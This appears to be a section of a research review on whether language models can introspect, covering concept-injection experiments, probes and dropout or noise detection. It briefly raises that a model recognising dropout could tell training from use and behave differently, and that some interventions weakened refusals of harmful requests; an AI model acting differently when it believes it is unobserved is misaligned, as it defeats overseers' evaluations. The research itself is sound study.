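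A model that acts on a preference must contain information about it, so a small adapter may be enough to connect that information to the model's answers. That connection may not have existed before the adapter was trained. Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task, in which case the results show what reports training can produce rather than what models can already do. The untrained Qwen's denials about the hints fit this view.

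Atkinson and colleagues provide the best evidence that models already have some ability to report their preferences. Their models were never trained to report them, and moving the preferences to earlier layers was enough to make the 14B model's reports more faithful. But this may be only an ability to put stored information into words. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce harder kinds of self-explanation, such as identifying which parts of the network produced an answer.

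### Linear preferences and small adapters

The preferences in these experiments are unusually easy to report. The weight of each attribute doesn't depend on the other attributes, so five numbers are enough. If Macbeth cared about a balcony only when the street was quiet, five weights couldn't express that. A model could then report its average weights accurately but leave out the rule that determined many of its choices. In their third test, Atkinson and colleagues also kept only adapters whose choices closely followed the linear formula.

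The adapters make the internal tests possible because the researchers know which weights contain the new preferences and can switch them off. A preference from a model's original training is mixed in with everything else the model learned. The similarity test, which turns an adapter up from zero, would first need some other way to isolate that preference.

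## Language models reporting changes to their own processing

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem finds that it is 97% sure the tiger is on the left. Two reports of "left" would produce this belief, but so would a fault that changed the number in its memory. If the agent stores only its current belief, it cannot tell which happened. If it also keeps a log of the reports, it can rerun its state-estimation function on them and check whether it gets the same belief.

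The text a language model has read stays available to it as a log of its observations. Researchers can alter the activations the network computes from this text without changing the text itself, then ask the model whether anything has changed. This resembles a fault in state estimation, since the observation is the same but the resulting internal state is different.

The comparison is only approximate. Activations are not a list of probabilities for states of the world, and the layers that interpret the text also help choose the next word, so altering them may change the policy too. Most of the experiments also overwrite one result of the computation, as a memory fault would, without changing the function that produced it.

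### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, introduced a method called *concept injection*. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words. He then added the vector to the activations at one layer while the model worked on a different prompt:

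h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at a token, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection.

In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in some trials, then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. An answer counts as correct if it is coherent, says yes, names the injected concept, and claims to detect something before it mentions the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model could have learned of the injection by reading its own words. In one trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then remarked that this was odd.

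Claude Opus 4.1, now an old model, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The result depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

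Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can separate its input from its processing. Lindsey injected an unrelated concept into a model while it read a sentence. The model could often name the concept when asked what word it was thinking about, and could often copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it, so the injection had not overwritten its record of the text. But the model did not have to work out where the concept came from, and the injection makes the model more likely to write that word.

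Altered activations can also make a model misreport whether it intended an earlier output. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. It more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it, when he had injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before the reply. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answers about what it had intended therefore apparently depended on its earlier activations.

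### Accurate reports by the wrong route

Causal bypassing could explain success in the naming part of Lindsey's experiment, since injecting a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it detects the injection. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett consider the detection part better evidence because the concept of bread has no obvious connection to the idea of having received an injection.

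A commenter on their post disagreed, using the example of a playwright who has bet $1,000 that he can work the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything. The playwright makes the patient answer "yes" so that he can mention an aardvark. An injection might likewise make a model more likely to mention bread, and so to answer "yes", because that answer lets it mention bread next.

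To test this, Lindsey invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread after either answer. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that penalised the model for naming any concept. The open models tested still detected some injections and gave no false alarms. Creating an opening to mention the concept therefore cannot explain all of the results.

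An injection might also just make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions in Opus 4.1, but the evidence on other models is mixed. The LessWrong post *Introspection or entropy?* compares how far an injection shifts a model towards "yes" on the detection question with how far it does so on factual questions whose answer is "no". It concludes that current open models do not meet its conditions for introspection.

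### How a disturbance changes the answer

Macar and colleagues traced what happens inside Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers, when they inject a concept at layer 37. The model detected about 39% of injections. They broke the network's computation down into *features*, components that each respond to a particular pattern, and found two groups that matter:

- *Evidence carriers*, mostly in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each responds to disturbances in its own preferred direction.
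- *Gates*, in later layers, are active by default and push the model towards answering "no". The evidence carriers suppress them.

The model answers "yes" when the carriers suppress the gates enough. Resetting the most important gates to the values they would have had without an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed values into a run without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

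This explains why unrelated concepts can all produce the same answer. For pairs of easily detected concepts, the researchers also injected the difference between the two vectors in each direction, and both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. This counts against the idea that detection depends on a single direction in the activations that means "yes", because a vector and its opposite could not then both trigger detection.

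Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported injected thoughts about 40% of the time, whether or not there was an injection. In OLMo, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training, false alarms fell to almost zero only after *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The same training can make a model too reluctant to answer "yes". When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector to the network raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms.

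A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that its network has not registered a disturbance. But an experiment that improves detection by changing how readily a model answers "yes" does not show that the model has gained new information about itself.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two much larger open models, with 821 concepts. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%. Neither model named the concept correctly more than 14% of the time at any layer. There were no false alarms, but Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%.

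Qwen guessed "apple" in 3,542 of the 4,733 cases where it named the wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant things whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to the concept, one would expect related wrong guesses, such as "cake" or "flour" for "bread".

Three further experiments suggest that detecting an injection and naming it are largely separate processes. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald made the model say the concept word instead of "Ok" before the question. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by at most 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began its answer. Detection stayed about the same, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. In the third, wrong guesses appeared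 after about 12 words and correct ones after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. A model thus seems to detect that something is unusual, and then either makes a default guess or is gradually steered toward the injected concept.

The controls show that even the first step is fragile. At many layers, an injection made Qwen report thoughts in *another* model as often as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where this happened less. At one of these, the injected model still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so these errors do not explain the whole effect.

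### Altered prompts and altered activations

A model that only detects that something is unusual may not be able to distinguish a cause in its input from one in its processing. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a third kind of trial to Lindsey's experiment. In these trials, they left the activations unchanged and put a statement such as "You can't stop thinking about poetry" in the prompt to push the model towards a concept.

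When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B rarely gave false alarms and detected some injections, as Claude had. But they also classed many of the altered prompts as injections. They had no way to report that the prompt had changed, so this was not clearly a mistake. When the researchers added that option, Llama performed close to chance, mostly choosing "injected thought", and Gemma mostly chose "nothing". Qwen2.5-72B, which had almost never reported an intervention with two options, could not distinguish injections from altered prompts with three. Different wording changed Llama's answers, but the model still attributed injections to the prompt about as often as to its activations.

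A robot with this ability would know that something was wrong, but not whether to clean its camera or repair its memory.

The experiment has some limits. In the trials with three options, Singh and colleagues report these models' results for injections at layer 2, close to where the text enters the network. A change there might resemble a change to the text more than a later injection would. However, they had also tried later layers, and chose the settings at which each model was most often correct. They acknowledge that for any given injection, some prompt could probably produce nearly the same activations, in which case no model could reliably distinguish the two using only the activations. But the model also has the prompt, so like the tiger agent with a log, it could check for a sentence about poetry, which these models apparently did not do.

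### Labels taken from a model's own activations

In *biofeedback*, people watch a display of their heart rate or brain activity and learn to control it. Li Ji-An and colleagues adapted the idea for language models in 2025. They measured a model's activations along a chosen direction while it processed sentences, and labelled each sentence by whether the measurement was high or low. They then showed the model some of the labelled sentences and asked it to predict the label of a new one. Models did well, which the researchers took as evidence that models can monitor their own activations.

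But the labels may also follow from what the sentences mean. One of the directions came from a classifier trained to detect morally wrong acts, so a sentence about telling a crying baby "I hated her" got one label and one about telling her "I loved her" got the other. A model could predict these labels by judging whether the act is wrong, without monitoring its activations along that direction.

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a classifier trained on shuffled moral labels. They could still measure the resulting direction, but it no longer corresponded to right and wrong, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. Another kind of direction captured the largest differences among the activations. For this kind, a simple classifier given only the network's initial representation of each word predicted the labels about as well as the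 model did.

They found the same in a later study of conflicting beliefs. A model that knows the capital of France is Paris reads a text claiming that it is Rome, and must predict on a three-level scale how strongly its own activations favour Paris. Gemma was right 48% of the time, compared with 57% for a classifier that saw only the initial representations of "France" and "Rome" but had more training examples.

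These controls show that models could succeed in the original tasks without self-knowledge. The shuffled-label results are weaker evidence that models lack self-knowledge altogether. People cannot report the activity of an arbitrary set of their neurons either, but they may still know whether they are in pain. Song and colleagues note that the value of a single neuron is probably too low-level for introspection, and the same could be true of an arbitrary direction. A fairer test would use a state that matters to the model's behaviour but that nobody could infer from the text.

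### Does introspection require a second-order process?

Singh and colleagues also argue that even a perfect score on a test of this kind could not establish introspection in the strong sense, because everything a language model does involves computing with its activations. When a model judges whether a film review is positive, it uses an internal representation of sentiment, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on that representation. A report of an injected thought also depends on activations, and seems special only because an observer cannot see those activations.

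On this view, introspection is a *second-order* process, whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. Research on people suggests this is a separate ability. Two people can do equally well on a memory test but differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and disrupting certain areas at the front of the brain can impair this match without impairing memory. Singh and colleagues therefore ask for similar evidence from inside language models, such as an intervention that disrupts reports about a computation but not the computation itself.

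A defender could point out that resetting the gates in Gemma removed about three quarters of the detections. But when the researchers began the answer for the model and asked it only to name the concept, its accuracy fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. So the model still had information about the concept after it mostly stopped reporting the injection. Singh and colleagues consider this line of work an important first step, but reply that the circuit may only detect anomalies, as other parts of a network detect grammatical errors. The result shows that the report has its own mechanism, but not that this mechanism represents the disturbance *as* a disturbance in the model's own processing. The failure to tell altered prompts from altered activations suggests that it does not.

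One could also reject the definition. Many successful detections would meet the weaker, causal definition from Comşa and Shanahan that *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* quotes. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's well-known 1977 theory of human introspection. In this comparison, a person may really notice that something unusual has happened in their mind and then make up an account of what it was. If that counts as introspection in people, it is hard to justify requiring more of a model.

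The definition matters less for an agent that has to correct its own mistakes. A simple alarm can be useful even if it isn't second-order, but the agent also needs to know which of its functions set it off.

### Finding the altered sentence

Researchers can avoid the bias towards "yes" by asking the model where a disturbance occurred. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B a list of nine numbered sentences and added a vector to its activations for one of them. The model then had to complete an answer with the number of the altered sentence, so random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

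Separately, they trained a *linear probe* to find the altered sentence from the model's activations at the point where it was about to answer. A probe of this kind calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each of the nine sentences and picks the highest. The researchers repeated the test on versions of the model saved during training, always with a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector:

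| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe could therefore recover the information almost perfectly very early in training, long before the model could report it. Even before any training, with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. In another test on random networks, with a stronger injection, a probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens of unrelated text. The architecture alone carries traces of a disturbance forward, because the activations at each token depend on those at earlier tokens.

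This makes a correct answer weaker evidence of self-knowledge. If a weighted sum is enough to find the altered sentence, the model only has to link one readily available signal to a digit. Success would suggest a broad ability to inspect its own computation if the model had to examine how it had processed all nine sentences. There may be no readily available signal for the questions people most want answered, such as which considerations led the model to a diagnosis.

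The model's success is also not trivial, because the probe learned from 288 trials with the correct answers, while the model received no examples. At some point in training, the model learned to connect a trace in its activations with the English word "altered" without being trained on this task. The early gap is harder to interpret, because a model trained on only 8.4 billion tokens may not yet be able to understand the question.

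The gap also depends on the layer where the vector is added. When Rubin and colleagues added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model was right only 37.7% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the probe. They chose layer 0 for their main comparison after seeing which settings gave the best answers. They also note that the model may not use the features the probe relies on, so the probe shows what information is available rather than how the model answers.

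### Noise and dropout

A concept vector's meaning can leak into the model's answer. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using disturbances that have no meaning. *Dropout* sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. With a dropout rate of one half, the activations 2, −1, 4 and 3 might become 4, 0, 8 and 0. *Gaussian noise* adds a small random number to each activation. The researchers applied one or the other at every layer while a model read a particular sentence. Disturbing every layer in this way is closer to changing the state-estimation function itself than injecting a single vector is.

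They tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. When only one of two sentences was disturbed, every model could identify which one at least 80% of the time if the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. The models were not simply choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question. Over a range of strengths at which they could locate the disturbance, they also answered correctly more than 95% of the time when asked which of two sentences was about animals.

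The researchers then showed the models one sentence and asked whether a disturbance had been applied. When none had been, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths in the range, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 96% for noise. The disturbances did not make them answer "yes" to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French.

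OLMo was an exception. It could locate disturbances but rarely reported one when it saw a single sentence. Preference training had made it answer "no" more often when unsure, without making it less sensitive. Its ability to locate disturbances had already begun to develop in pretraining. This fits the other findings on OLMo, in which the traces appear first, then the ability to point to them, and later training determines how readily the model reports them.

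Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became more accurate for both types as the disturbance grew stronger. Qwen3-32B had a strong preference for the answer "dropout":

| Strength | Correct when dropout was applied | Correct when noise was applied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 95.8% | 4.4% | 50.1% |
| Highest | 99.0% | 14.5% | 56.8% |

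The average rose only from chance to 57%, but the preference makes this figure understate the model's ability. When the labels were "masking" and "jitter" instead, the model had almost no initial preference, and its accuracy for noise reached 86.7%. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. The two Qwen models also learned more slowly from examples when the researchers swapped the labels, as though they already associated each disturbance with its correct name.

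Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a simple probe could easily tell dropout from noise. They cannot explain how a model connects the difference to the names of disturbances it has only read about, since its developers do not report having used either one in training. They ruled out several simple explanations, including, for most models, that disturbed sentences merely seem less probable. The model has some information about how its processing changed, not only that it changed, but this result is clear for only two models and one pair of disturbances.

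Some developers apply dropout during training and switch it off afterwards. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model that recognised dropout could tell training from ordinary use and behave differently in each, whatever the prompt said. Many recent models are trained without dropout, which limits this particular risk.

### Training reports to follow the right signal

If models do not reliably report the state researchers ask about, training may help, but ordinary examples can teach them to infer the state from the input instead. Suppose a certain activation pattern appears whenever a model reads a rude message. A model trained on ordinary messages to report the pattern could just judge whether each message is rude. Researchers can make this strategy unreliable by adding the pattern while the model reads a polite message, or removing it while the model reads a rude one, and basing the correct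 answer on whether the pattern is present. If they do this in half of the examples, judging the message gives the right answer only half the time.

*Interventional training* is based on this idea. Rubin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zilu Tang and colleagues, which found that models can report an internal signal accurately by relying on other information that correlates with it, and that training on interventions reduces this reliance. The method addresses the weakness of the biofeedback tasks, where the labels correlated with the meaning of the sentences. A model can still bypass the signal if an intervention has side effects that the model can learn to recognise instead.

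Training on injections can also make detection far more reliable. Macar and colleagues describe a study by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa in which a trained model detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts. It raised no false alarms, and none of the concepts had appeared in training. As with the introspection adapters, the training may have created this ability rather than brought out an existing one. The training also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

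A trained or untrained model should at least give the same report about the same intervention when the surrounding text changes. *Counterfactual Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) tested this on three open models by keeping the intervention fixed and varying the examples in the prompt. The models reported different mechanisms depending on the examples. The paper recommends that benchmarks require reports to stay stable under such changes before counting accuracy as evidence.
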